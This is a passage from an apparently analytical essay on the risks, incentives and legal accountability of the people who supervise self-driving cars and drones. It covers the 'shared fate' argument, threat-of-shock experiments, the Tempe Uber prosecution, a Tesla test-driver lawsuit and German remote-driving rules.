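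Robotaxi companies would learn more from how shifts affect overseers than from how strikes do, because their remote assistants cover a service that runs day and night but rarely see anyone die and do not kill anyone on purpose. They may still see upsetting things. The Waymo assistant in Michigan who called the emergency services in January 2026 was dealing with a car that had just hit a nine-year-old girl. An assistant whose wrong answer led to a death might suffer more than someone who only witnessed it.

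Being on board can increase the psychological harm to an overseer as well as the physical danger. A safety driver in a fatal crash would see and hear it directly, and might also feel responsible. Train drivers who hit someone on the track are in a similar position, and some develop PTSD even though they usually escape physical injury and can do almost nothing to prevent the collision.

### When the overseer becomes the target

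Operating a machine from a distance protects people from its crashes but not from attack. In Ukraine, both armies hunt for drone pilots because killing an experienced crew does more damage than shooting down a cheap drone. Many pilots work within a few kilometres of the front line, in reach of artillery and enemy drones. The enemy can trace radio signals to the control station or follow a returning drone to its crew. To avoid being found or hit, pilots hide in basements, place antennas some distance away, or control drones through a fibre-optic cable, which gives off no radio signal.

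For these pilots, the danger depends on their distance from the enemy, not on what happens to the drone. A crew can lose a dozen drones without being hurt, or be killed while its drone is still flying normally. An American pilot who controls a Reaper by satellite from Nevada has the same kind of job, and both are remote overseers when the aircraft flies itself. But the pilot in Nevada is much safer because the fighting is far away.

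Civilian drone pilots face a much smaller version of this risk. They usually stand outdoors watching a screen or the sky, so they may not notice someone approaching. In 2014 police in Connecticut charged a woman with assaulting a 17-year-old who had been flying a camera drone at a beach. Overseers in cars can also attract hostility. In 2018 a man in Chandler, Arizona, pointed a revolver at a Waymo car with a safety driver inside. A remote assistant in an office is much harder for an angry passer-by to find.

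### Harms by post

The table rates the evidence that each harm occurs, not how common the harm is. "Strong" means official records or several independent accounts document it. "Moderate" means there are studies or a few official reports, but they are small or partly conflict. "Weak" means the evidence is a single case or an inference from similar work. "Unknown" means there is no good direct evidence either way. Legal exposure is the risk that an overseer personally faces charges or claims, as the safety driver in Tempe did.

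| Post | Physical injury | Psychological harm | Fatigue-related illness | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Sprains, back pain and whiplash (strong) | Trauma after a fatal crash (weak) | Drowsiness at work (strong), lasting illness unknown | Criminal charges (strong, but one case) |
| Safety monitor | Minor injuries in crashes (moderate) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Support crew near the machine | Collision with the machine (moderate) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
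| Remote driver of a car | Eye strain and motion sickness (moderate) | Unknown | Unknown | Claims after a crash (weak) |
| Remote assistant | None from the vehicle | Distress after seeing a crash (weak) | Overload in short experiments (moderate), lasting illness unknown | Unknown |
| Air Force drone crew | None from the aircraft | PTSD and other disorders (moderate), no clear excess over other pilots | Chronic fatigue (moderate) | Unknown |
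| Drone pilot near a front line | Death or wounds from enemy attack (strong) | Combat trauma (weak) | Unknown | Unknown |

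## Does sharing the physical risk make an overseer more careful?

Joslin, who teaches aeronautics at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in the United States, argues that sharing the aircraft's fate affects people's judgement. A pilot on the ground will not be hurt if the flight goes wrong, and so may accept risks that a pilot on board would refuse. If nobody is on board, a crash may destroy only the aircraft. But if an air taxi's pilot is on the ground, the passengers' lives depend on how much risk that pilot will accept.

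Joslin finds support in accident reports on American military drones, and sees in them a "somewhat laissez-faire and disconnected attitude" to the aircraft. During one crash, a crew member remarked, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky." Such remarks are weak evidence, because Joslin quotes only crews that crashed and does not compare them with cockpit crews, who also train to stay calm. Another crew said it was "in the soup", meaning in cloud, and did not know what the aircraft was doing, which sounds more like a lack of information than a lack of concern. Investigators may also overlook a lack of shared fate, because the usual system for classifying human error in accidents does not directly account for it.

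People still make this argument. In July, the trade publication DroneLife (2026) wrote that the absence of shared fate worsens attention tunnelling, in which a pilot concentrates on one thing, such as a camera feed, and misses another, such as a battery running low.

### When own danger would change a decision

A simple model shows when the argument should hold. Suppose overseers consider only the consequences for themselves. They will then pay attention during a shift if

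cost of paying attention < p × (s × H + L)

Here p is the overseer's estimate of the chance that failing to pay attention during the shift will lead to a crash, and s is the chance that such a crash injures the overseer. H is how bad the injury would be for them, and L covers every other penalty, such as guilt, dismissal or prosecution. For a remote overseer, s is 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers on a single scale of harm to the overseer, that the effort and boredom of paying attention for a shift count as 20, an injury as 1,000,000, and other penalties for a crash as 50,000. If one crash in ten would injure an overseer on board, the average harm to that person from a crash is 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 50,000, or 150,000, compared with 50,000 for a remote overseer.

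| Believed chance of a crash (p) | Expected loss on board | Expected loss at a desk | Who pays attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 5 | Neither |
| 1 in 5,000 | 30 | 10 | Only the overseer on board |
| 1 in 2,000 | 75 | 25 | Both |

The overseer on board starts paying attention once p exceeds 20 ÷ 150,000, or 1 in 7,500. The remote overseer does so only above 20 ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 2,500. Sharing the risk therefore affects the decision to pay attention only when p is between these two values.

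If the software improves until a crash seems less likely than 1 in 7,500 per shift, the overseer on board stops watching too. Complacency has the same effect, because it makes the software seem safer than it is. Tiredness makes watching take more effort. If that effort rises from 20 to 35, an overseer on board who puts the risk at 1 in 5,000 will no longer think it worth watching.

In the model, an employer could get the same effect with a remote overseer by tripling L from 50,000 to 150,000. Physical danger therefore works like any other penalty, and it would matter most where the other penalties are weak.

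If only pedestrians are at risk, as in the Tempe crash, s is close to 0 even for an overseer in the car. In the model, that overseer therefore has no more reason to watch than one at a desk.

Overseers do not calculate like this, and they cannot decide to stay alert for hours. Some drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track were looking straight at an object when they hit it. The model describes whether an overseer has a reason to try harder, and sharing the danger can only help if trying harder improves their performance.

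### Can a moving seat stand in for danger?

Joslin suggests giving remote pilots a "virtual shared fate" by reproducing what they would sense on board. This could involve vibration, noise, smells, gusts of wind, sudden changes of temperature and a virtual reality headset. According to Joslin, studies have found that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when a moving platform gives them a sensation of shared fate. These studies would support the argument that danger makes overseers more careful if that sensation were a form of fear. But the pilots might manoeuvre less aggressively just because the platform lets them feel what the aircraft is doing.

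James Hing and Paul Oh, engineers at Drexel University, described one such platform in a volume on uncrewed aircraft edited by Valavanis, Oh and Piegl (2008). Accident investigators had noticed that drone pilots often made needlessly risky manoeuvres, and psychologists suggested to Hing and Oh that the lack of shared fate might be the reason. Hing and Oh also had a more mundane explanation, that pilots on the ground don't feel the forces that make pilots on board ease off in a hard turn, and so may overstress the aircraft without realising it.

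Their system measured how fast a drone was rotating and moved a cockpit on the ground to match. They wanted, among other things, to find out how this would affect pilots' decisions and willingness to take risks. When they wrote the paper, they were still preparing to test pilots and had tested only the equipment, using a model aeroplane. In flight, the sensor wrongly indicated most of the time that the nose was pitching up, which drove the cockpit to the limit of its movement. The paper therefore presents the shared-fate idea as a hypothesis, without evidence.

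In *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs*, Robuffo Giordano, Deusch and colleagues had volunteers sit in a cabin on the end of a large robot arm and fly a small four-rotor drone in an indoor hall, using the picture from its camera. They had to keep the drone hovering within a box three centimetres across for three seconds. Four of the 16 volunteers could not do this at all, leaving 12. In some trials, the cabin tilted with the drone, with the tilt tripled to make it noticeable. In others, the cabin pushed the person towards the target or did not move. Each volunteer also flew a computer simulation of the drone.

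When the cabin tilted with the drone, people moved the control stick about 13% less than when it stayed still, and they took about as long, averaging 68 seconds compared with 67. With the simulated drone, they moved the stick 22% less but took 60 seconds instead of 45. Robuffo Giordano and colleagues call this gentler flying "shared fate" and compare it to how a pilot on board behaves, but they attribute it to better situational awareness.

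That explanation fits the results better than fear does. The volunteers were equally safe whether or not the cabin moved. They were also gentler with the simulated drone, which could not crash into anything real. Discomfort could also explain the results, because a sharp movement of the stick also tilted the person who made it. Pushing people towards the target did not make them gentler, but this doesn't rule out discomfort, because those pushes depended on the drone's position and not directly on the stick.

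If motion made people more cautious, they should also have used the stick less in other experiments. In *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (2014), people tried to keep a simulated aircraft in position while gusts pushed it sideways. With motion feedback they performed better and used the stick more, possibly because they felt each gust sooner and could correct for it. In the Delft experiment with the Toyota Prius, a moving platform did not improve driving.

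All these experiments varied what people felt but not the danger they were in, so they do not show that sharing the physical risk makes an overseer more careful. They do give designers a reason to tell remote overseers more about the machine's movements. A vibrating stick or a clear display of the load on the wings might do this as well as a moving cabin.

### Drivers feel safer than people watching a screen

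Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, found that people watching a road on video rated it as riskier than people travelling on it in a car did. We would expect the opposite if being in danger made people more aware of risk. Thirteen people drove a 180 km route in New Zealand, and ten others travelled it as passengers while a research assistant drove. A tone sounded at 13 places, and each person rated how unsafe they felt from 1 to 10. Another 14 people rated video clips of the same places in a laboratory.

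On average, drivers gave the lowest ratings and video viewers gave the highest. The difference between drivers and passengers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.075). Passengers did not differ significantly from viewers (p = 0.70), although passengers, unlike viewers, could have been hurt in a crash. This suggests that controlling the car affects the ratings more than riding in it does. Drivers can slow down when a road worries them, and they may overestimate their own skill.

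An earlier experiment by Horswill and McKenna, which Starkey and Charlton describe, supports this explanation. Everyone watched the same video of a drive and said how fast they would go. Those who imagined driving chose speeds about 10 km/h faster than the car in the video, and those who imagined being a passenger chose speeds about 6 km/h faster. Nobody was in danger, so the difference between the groups came from imagined control alone.

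Drivers and passengers both rated the narrow, winding places as riskier than the wide, straight ones, while people watching video rated them about the same. Control can't explain this effect of being on the road, since passengers showed it too. The groups differed mainly on straight roads with good visibility. People in the car may have had a better feel for which places were difficult, but their ratings did not match engineers' risk scores for the road any better than those of people watching video. The correlation was 0.28 for drivers, 0.37 for passengers and 0.53 for people watching video, and none was statistically significant with only 13 places.

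The study is a limited test of the shared-fate argument. With only ten passengers, it could have missed a real difference between them and the people watching video. The passengers were also in little danger, since the research assistant kept to the speed limit. The researchers asked drivers how safe they felt but asked the people watching video how risky the road seemed, which is a slightly different question. They also measured opinions about risk, not how carefully anyone watched the road.

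Still, the result suggests that moving someone from a desk to the driver's seat, which increases s, may also reduce p, the chance of a crash as that person sees it. Suppose a safety driver puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and a remote overseer of the same car puts it at 1 in 2,000. The expected loss is then 15 for the safety driver and 25 for the remote overseer, so only the remote overseer is attentive. Nobody knows whether their beliefs differ that much, because a rating from 1 to 10 does not translate into a probability.

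Overseers also differ from the people in this study in how much control they have. A safety monitor is closer to a passenger than to a driver, and a remote assistant may have even less control. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed an interface in which a remote operator chooses a command such as "bypass from left" and the car steers itself. If control makes people feel safe, a remote assistant may worry more about the same manoeuvre than a safety driver.

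### Working under threat of an electric shock

Researchers can't put people in serious danger, but they can threaten them with a painful electric shock while keeping everything else the same. This comes much closer to varying the overseer's own danger than a moving platform does.

Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013), in *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, had 22 people press a key whenever they saw an equals sign and do nothing when they saw a circle. The circle appeared in fewer than one trial in ten, so pressing became a habit. Safe blocks alternated with blocks in which a shock could come at any time, each lasting just under two minutes.

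Under threat, people correctly held back on 79% of the circles, compared with 70% when they were safe. Their speed and accuracy in responding to the equals signs were the same in both conditions. They had more anxious thoughts under threat but fewer thoughts about unrelated things. A remote assistant who has approved a hundred sensible plans in a row faces a similar temptation to press the button again, so a little anxiety might conceivably help.

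But participants could not prevent the shocks by performing well, so the experiment tested the effect of anxiety, not of having a reason to be careful. Robinson and colleagues also doubt that their participants became more vigilant. They think the threat made it easier to stop a habitual movement, because the circle was already easy to see. The task took about 15 minutes, far less than an overseer's shift.

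Later results are less encouraging. In *The impact of induced anxiety on affective response inhibition*, Aylward, Valton and colleagues (2017) gave a version with emotional faces to 46 people at one public science event and 55 at another. The threat of shock slowed their reactions but did not make them better at holding back, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The review *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* describes mixed results for tasks in which people must ignore misleading information. The threat of shock made people worse in some experiments, made them better in others, and had no specific effect in one.

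A threat may help people see faint things. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* (de Voogd, Hagenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 52 people had to say whether a striped pattern had appeared briefly on a screen. They were better at telling whether it had appeared when they might get a shock. An overseer on board might also notice a dim shape on the road sooner. However, the participants were looking for the pattern in every trial, and it appeared in half of them, while an overseer may wait weeks for a dangerous mistake.

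*Threat-induced prosocial behavior* describes a design much closer to the shared-fate argument, because people could prevent shocks by performing well. They worked in pairs and had to respond quickly to a target after a cue that appeared on either the correct or the wrong side. In one condition, good performance could spare them a shock. In another, it could spare their anonymous partner one, and in a third, nobody was under threat. Because the task stayed the same, the researchers could compare the effect of people's own danger with that of danger to someone else.

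The experiment found "enhanced exogenous attention to protect others from harm", meaning that a sudden cue caught people's attention better when a stranger was at risk. People can evidently try harder for someone else's sake, which makes L larger in the model. Remote overseers may therefore have a reason to be careful even though they are safe. But the stranger in this experiment faced an immediate threat, and a remote overseer may find it harder to care about a pedestrian who will probably never appear.

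### Distance from the people at risk

Remote work may weaken concern for others by putting distance between overseers and the people they could harm. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested this in 2017. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how they gave each of 317 students ten ladybirds in plastic capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. The students had to kill at least two to test the machine properly, but could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others watched and heard it by video link.

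Participants on the video link tried to kill more ladybirds, although the machine was fake and none died. It made little difference whether they believed the machine was nearby or on the other side of the country. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) adds that students who tried to kill more reported fewer negative feelings about it.

The experiment varied the students' distance from the victims. No student was in danger at either distance, so a loss of shared fate cannot explain the result. It suggests that being near the people at risk could make overseers more careful even if the overseers themselves were safe, for instance in a chase vehicle. However, ladybirds are very different from pedestrians. The students also chose to kill on instruction, while an overseer who lets a car hit someone has usually failed to notice or to act in time.

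Watching from far away does not always make people feel detached. Lee, in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, interviewed Royal Air Force drone crews and concluded that their long watches can make them more emotionally involved with a target. Lee's crews may differ from Rutchick's students because the crews get to know the person on the screen. A remote assistant who looks at a street for 20 seconds doesn't get to know the people on it.

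People also worry that remote control feels like a game. In *From Canada to Japan* (Capy, Kwok and colleagues, 2025), 24 people in Canada used hand controllers to move a bottle with each of two robot arms, one in the same room and the other about 10,000 km away in Japan. They watched both robots on a screen, and a researcher stood next to each one, ready to press an emergency button.

Participants rated each robot from 1 (felt like a video game) to 7 (felt like a real robot). The robot in the room scored 4.9 and the one in Japan 4.2. People were also slightly less likely to feel that they could accidentally harm the researcher in Japan, at 2.7 out of 7 compared with 3.5. Critics of remote work would expect differences in this direction, but neither was statistically significant, and 24 people are too few to rule out a real effect. The two robots were also different models, and the connection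 to Japan added a delay of about a second. The experiment mainly varied how far participants were from the person at risk. Their own danger from a small robot arm in the room was slight, and they felt about equally safe with both robots.

Remote control need not make people careless, even if it feels like a game. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators’ accuracy and confidence of decisions*, had 60 people (video game players, private pilots and professional pilots) supervise a simulated cargo drone and make 21 decisions at three levels of danger. The game players were less overconfident than the others. As the danger in the scenario rose, people became less confident and less accurate.

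This experiment varied the stakes for the aircraft and others, while the participants remained safe. It does not support the idea that higher stakes alone improve decisions. Accuracy dropped on the more dangerous decisions, but these may simply have been harder. If so, the drop is weak evidence of how people respond to danger.

### How danger can make overseers worse

Fear can narrow people's attention when they need to look around. In *Centralized gaze as an adaptive component of defensive states in humans*, people could avoid a shock by responding quickly to a prompt at the edge of their view, but their gaze still drew in towards the centre while they waited. Robinson and colleagues cite another experiment in which a threat of shock made people worse at searching a crowded display but did not affect an easy search. Watching a busy junction is more like searching the crowded display. DroneLife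 attributes attention tunnelling to the absence of danger, but these results suggest that danger can cause it too.

An overseer in danger may also take over unnecessarily. In the invented example, a crash is three times as bad for the overseer on board as for the one at a desk. If an unnecessary takeover is equally bad for both, the one on board should take over on a third as much evidence. That overseer would catch more of the software's mistakes but also interrupt it more often when it is right.

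Fear by itself may not make an overseer more careful. De Voogd and colleagues found that people under threat became better at seeing a pattern but no more inclined to say it was there. An overseer's threshold for acting may depend on what they stand to lose by missing something rather than on how anxious they are.

Danger to the overseer can also set their interests against those of people outside the vehicle. If a child runs into the road and the only way to miss them is to steer into a parked lorry, an overseer on board has to risk injury to do it, while a remote driver does not. Ordinary braking can create a smaller conflict of the same kind, because hard stops have injured safety drivers. Someone who has had whiplash may hesitate to brake hard for what might be a plastic bag.

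Lee recounts how James McCudden, a British fighter pilot in the First World War, hid between the sun and a German aircraft and shot it down before its crew saw him. McCudden disliked killing people this way, but it improved his chances of survival. Wartime pilots are an extreme case, since they are trying to kill people outside their aircraft. But the example illustrates that sharing the danger gives people a reason to protect their own craft without giving them a reason to protect everyone else.

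The shared-fate argument is therefore most convincing for an airliner, where almost anything that kills the passengers would also kill the pilot. It is weaker for a city robotaxi, because many of the people it could kill are on foot or on bicycles. An overseer on board an otherwise uncrewed cargo ship would have a strong personal reason to avoid running aground, but a much weaker one to avoid hitting a small fishing boat.

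### Getting used to the risk

People who face the same danger every day may stop noticing it, or they may adjust their behaviour to it, which psychologists call risk compensation. Starkey and Charlton outline two theories of how drivers do this. According to Gerald Wilde and Ray Fuller, drivers accept a certain level or range of risk and change their driving to stay there. If the car or road becomes safer, they may speed up or pay less attention. Heikki Summala instead thinks that drivers try to feel no risk at all and adjust their driving only when something makes them uneasy.

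If Wilde and Fuller are right, a safety driver may offset some of the benefit of better software or a stronger car by watching less closely. If Summala is right, the danger of a crash, however serious, has almost no effect on the driver during a smooth drive and starts to matter only when the car does something alarming. An overseer who has not been watching may then react too late.

Experiments on how much risk drivers feel do not settle which theory is right. Fuller and colleagues showed people videos of roads at increasing speeds and found that the feeling of risk rose steadily. Ben Lewis-Evans and colleagues found that it stayed low up to a certain speed and then rose. They found a similar threshold for following distance, with people feeling more at risk once they were less than two seconds behind the car in front. A robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit and leaves a large gap would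 rarely cross either threshold, so its safety driver might feel no danger for weeks.

Other studies that Starkey and Charlton cite suggest that drivers go more slowly and keep to the speed limit better on roads they consider risky. A safety driver does not choose the car's speed, and can respond to a feeling of danger only by watching harder or taking over. These studies are therefore not direct evidence that feeling in danger makes people supervise better.

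Professional pride can also make people disregard danger. Lee describes how the Royal Air Force built its idea of a good pilot on courage and self-sacrifice under extreme risk. In 1940, James Nicolson was about to abandon his burning fighter when he saw an enemy aircraft, and he stayed to shoot it down. He was badly burned and received the Victoria Cross. In a much smaller way, an employer who praises test drivers for keeping their nerve and letting the software continue could teach them to ignore a danger that is supposed to make them careful.

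### An experiment on danger alone

None of these studies varied overseers' own danger while they supervised a machine for hours. Researchers could do this in a driving simulator. Everyone would have the same seat, screens, controls and single car, and the software would make a rare mistake that leads to a simulated crash unless the overseer steps in. Only the consequences of missing it would differ between four groups:

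- **No penalty:** nothing happens to the overseer.
- **Shock:** the overseer receives a painful but harmless electric shock.
- **Fine:** the overseer loses an amount of money that they had earlier judged to be as bad as the shock.
- **Unavoidable shock:** the overseer receives shocks at the same moments as a partner in the shock group, whatever they do themselves.

If danger helps because it gives people a reason to watch, the shock and fine groups should do equally well, and better than the group that faces no penalty. If physical danger has a special effect, the shock group should do better than the fine group. If anxiety alone keeps people alert, unavoidable shocks should help about as much as avoidable ones. The researchers would have to record needless takeovers and where people looked, as well as missed mistakes, because someone who takes over at the slightest doubt will miss very little.

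Researchers could also test whether sharing the risk leads overseers to protect other people as well as themselves. In another version of the experiment, overseers would receive a shock only when the simulated car hit something solid, not when it hit a pedestrian. If they missed more of the mistakes that endangered pedestrians than overseers who faced no penalty, their own danger would be drawing their attention away from people outside the car.

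The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people catch 70% of the mistakes without a penalty and 80% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 mistakes in each group. Mistakes have to be rare for the experiment to resemble real oversight, so each person might face only two in a session. Each group would then need about 145 people, and somewhat more because a person who misses one mistake is more likely to miss the other.

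A laboratory shock would still differ from a crash, because overseers would know that the shock was fairly likely and would do no lasting harm, while a serious injury at work is very unlikely and could change their lives. In the model, a small chance of a terrible injury can count as much as a large chance of a mild one, but people may treat a chance of 1 in 5,000 as zero. Researchers could partly test this by making the shock rarer and stronger for some people, within limits an ethics committee would accept.

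## What do employers and the law give overseers reason to do?

An overseer who misses a mistake may lose a bonus, a job or, very rarely, their freedom. Employers and lawmakers can change these penalties far more easily than the danger of a crash, and can apply them to remote overseers as well as those on board. But employers also reward things other than catching mistakes, such as covering a lot of miles, which can make oversight worse.

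### What managers check

Some developers employ overseers directly, while others hire them through contractors, as Waymo does with some of its test drivers. A contractor that wants to keep its contract may hesitate to report that its staff are exhausted or that the developer's software frightens them. The developer may also hold the recordings that would show how well each person worked.

An overseer paid by the hour earns the same whether or not they watch the road, so their incentive to watch depends a lot on what managers check. Uber gave the Tempe safety driver a performance award but, as far as investigators could tell, never reviewed video of the driver at work, so the award can hardly have been based on attention.

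Remote assistants are easier to check because a computer can record every question and answer. In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, the journalist Yoshida reports Koopman's observation that companies insist remote assistants have no safety role, yet emphasise safety records and close monitoring when asked about the assistants' qualifications. Koopman suspects that companies avoid admitting the safety role because regulation would follow.

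### Reasons to step in too late

In *Former Uber Backup Driver* (2018), former safety drivers describe long hours with little stimulus while Uber aimed to accumulate miles. One was proud of covering 30,000 to 40,000 safe autonomous miles but had lost the job for using a phone while the car was moving. High mileage is therefore poor evidence that someone was watching. Another said Uber had dismissed him for rolling through a stop sign, which he disputed.

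Published statistics may also discourage takeovers. Companies that test in California must report certain disengagements, and a low number looks good to investors and journalists. A manager who wants a low number might question every takeover, although the rules require drivers to take over when necessary for safety. Passengers can add to the pressure, because they notice a hard stop but not the collision it might have prevented.

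Fear of blame can also discourage safety drivers from taking over. A driver who takes over and then hits something was in control at the moment of impact, while one who leaves the software in charge can blame the software.

In the earlier example, the overseer needed evidence of about 5 to 1 before intervening. If managers' complaints make a needless intervention feel four times as bad, the overseer will wait for evidence of about 20 to 1. Some real faults won't look that obvious until it is too late to brake.

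Some employers may ask for late takeovers. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* describes a Tesla "Rodeo Team", which Business Insider first reported on in 2024. To produce training data for the software, its drivers let cars get into dangerous situations and intervened only at the last possible moment. At 35 mph, a car travels almost 16 metres for each extra second the driver waits.

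Engineers have a legitimate reason to want drivers to wait before taking over, because if a driver takes over early, nobody sees whether the software would have corrected itself. But Waymo let drivers take over when they saw fit, then simulated what the car would have done next. Simulations can be wrong, but they don't endanger people near the car while its driver waits to see what happens.

Fear of blame can also make people too cautious. A remote assistant who wrongly tells a car to go may cause a crash that investigators can trace to a single click, but one who tells it to wait will rarely face an inquiry, even if the car holds up traffic. Severe personal penalties might therefore prevent some dangerous moves but leave more cars stopped in the road.

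### A lawsuit over test drivers in Houston

Javier Medrano, a former Tesla manager, is suing the company in a federal court in Houston, alleging that it dismissed him after he complained about safety. No court has ruled on his allegations. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*, he represents himself and now works for a rival. Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment.

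Medrano supervised test drivers who rode in the cars. He alleges that Tesla increased their number from 15 to 38, who worked in three shifts around the clock, without adding another manager, although its own baseline was one manager for every 15 drivers. He also alleges that they worked 60 to 80 hours a week on average.

His duties included auditing driving clips, riding along each week and handling incidents, according to Campbell. If 38 people worked 60 to 80 hours a week each, they would produce 2,280 to 3,040 hours of work. A manager who spent 20 hours a week on video could watch less than 1% of that at normal speed, compared with about 2% for 15 people. Both shares are small, and drivers who know they are rarely checked have less reason to follow the rules.

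Medrano says he raised staffing concerns in February 2025 and received an ultimatum about his own performance. At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March, one of the test cars was in a crash. Electrek reports that it hit a member of the public. Medrano says he took the emergency call while asleep, gave the driver unsafe guidance and could not remember it afterwards. The driver stayed at the scene for about an hour, and an allegedly impaired stranger approached her there.

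The Next Web reports that someone from human resources allegedly told him to put his phone on "Do Not Disturb". Tesla dismissed him on 1 May, and the complaint says he lost a stock award due within days. Tesla then allegedly promoted one of his subordinates into his job and brought in two team leaders from Dallas.

Medrano has an interest in presenting Tesla as negligent. Tesla may have had other reasons to dismiss him, and its Autopilot director reportedly blamed him for failing to delegate. If the allegations are true, the test drivers faced physical risk in the cars while their employer made it harder for them to stay alert and get help. The Next Web identifies the drivers as members of the Rodeo Team, but Electrek and Campbell do not mention that connection.

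### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

The safety driver in Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person prosecutors charged over the crash. The case first went from Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa's prosecutors had a possible conflict of interest. The county had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019).

On 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She thought the video probably did not show the collision accurately, and she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen at that speed and in that light. Because Uber was no longer a possible defendant, Maricopa no longer had a conflict and took the case back. Uber had already settled with the family of Elaine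 Herzberg, the woman who died, according to Fortune (2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment on 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), the offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

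The two sides disagreed about why she was looking down. Prosecutors said she was streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. If her lawyers were right, part of the distraction came from her employer. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

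The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The defence argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Both arguments have some force. Uber had made a lapse more likely and more dangerous, but Vasquez could still have watched the road.

### Blaming the nearest person

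The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its maker. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public attention centred on the pilots' errors, although they had to take over suddenly from automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand.

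The Tempe case partly fits this idea. Uber decided to put one person in each car, switch off Volvo's emergency braking and delay the software's hard braking, yet only Vasquez was convicted. But she had working brakes and time to use them. The term better fits someone who is watching and still fails to act, like the 28% of drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track who hit an object while looking at it.

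Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, defends Vasquez more strongly. It criticises the Tempe police for ignoring evidence that people who supervise self-driving cars perform much worse than ordinary drivers. It argues that the NTSB discussed this evidence but then contradicted its own analysis by blaming her. The criticism of the police seems fair if they judged her by how fast an ordinary driver reacts. The evidence is less convincing as an excuse for looking at a phone for a long time, because poor performance while supervising is a reason to take more precautions.

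One reply to Elish is that overseers need some duties of their own. *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024), from Australia's National Transport Commission, points out that a remote operator could work carelessly even if the company did everything reasonably practicable. If only the company were liable, that operator might have little to fear beyond dismissal.

The threat of punishment can only deter things people choose to do. It might stop someone from picking up a phone or starting a shift without sleep, but it cannot prevent the gradual loss of attention that Mackworth found in healthy volunteers. It can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. American aviation regulators address this by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot promptly files a safety report. A robotaxi company could similarly protect overseers who report a lapse and still dismiss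 those who hide one.

### When does advice become driving?

Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, so few people would dispute that she had a duty to watch the road. It is less clear who is responsible when a remote assistant makes a mistake. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman explores this with a thought experiment about a vehicle that follows a fixed track on a public road and only has to stop and go at traffic lights.

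1. A driver on board mistakes a red light for green, presses the accelerator and causes a crash. The driver is responsible.
2. The driver moves to a remote desk with the same pedals and makes the same mistake. If the light was visible on the screen, the responsibility is the same.
3. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
4. Software now makes most decisions, and the person watches and corrects it.
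5. The software becomes reliable enough that the person connects only when it asks whether a light is red or green.
6. A machine-learning system processes the person's answer, but "go" almost always makes the vehicle go.
7. The company changes the job title to "remote assistant" and says that the software alone is driving.

Koopman argues that the last step cannot remove the person's responsibility, because nothing technical changes in it. He fears that if it did, victims would have nobody to sue for carelessness. They would have to bring a product liability claim, which is expensive and hard to win, and show that the vehicle was defective, even though the fault might have been a wrong click and not the design.

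Koopman argues persuasively against using job titles to decide who is responsible. But Koopman, an engineer and not a lawyer, may overstate how much a title matters in court. American judges generally look at what a person did and whether harm was foreseeable, and an employer is usually liable for its employees' carelessness at work. A victim could argue that this rule covers an assistant who clicked "green" at a red light. Proving the carelessness may be a bigger obstacle than the job title, because the company holds the recording of what the assistant saw.

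The steps also differ in how much the person can know. Someone who has watched the road for ten minutes is more likely to answer correctly than someone who has just opened a request. It would therefore be fairer to judge a remote assistant by whether a careful person with the same information and the same few seconds would have made the same mistake. Holding assistants to the standard of a driver on board would make them "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little control over.

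### Germany separates remote drivers from technical supervisors

Germany has different rules for the two kinds of remote work. A transport ministry ordinance, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), covers people who drive from a distance. It took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, according to *Germany*, by the law firm Bird & Bird.

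Under the German ordinance, remote drivers and their equipment must be in Germany. A driver must be at least 21, have held a suitable licence for three years without a break, and work for the vehicle's keeper, which rules out contractors. The keeper must train drivers in latency, workload, situational awareness and motion sickness from screens, and in taking the perspective of passengers and other road users. Perspective-taking might counteract some of the emotional distance of remote work, though the ordinance is not evidence that it does.

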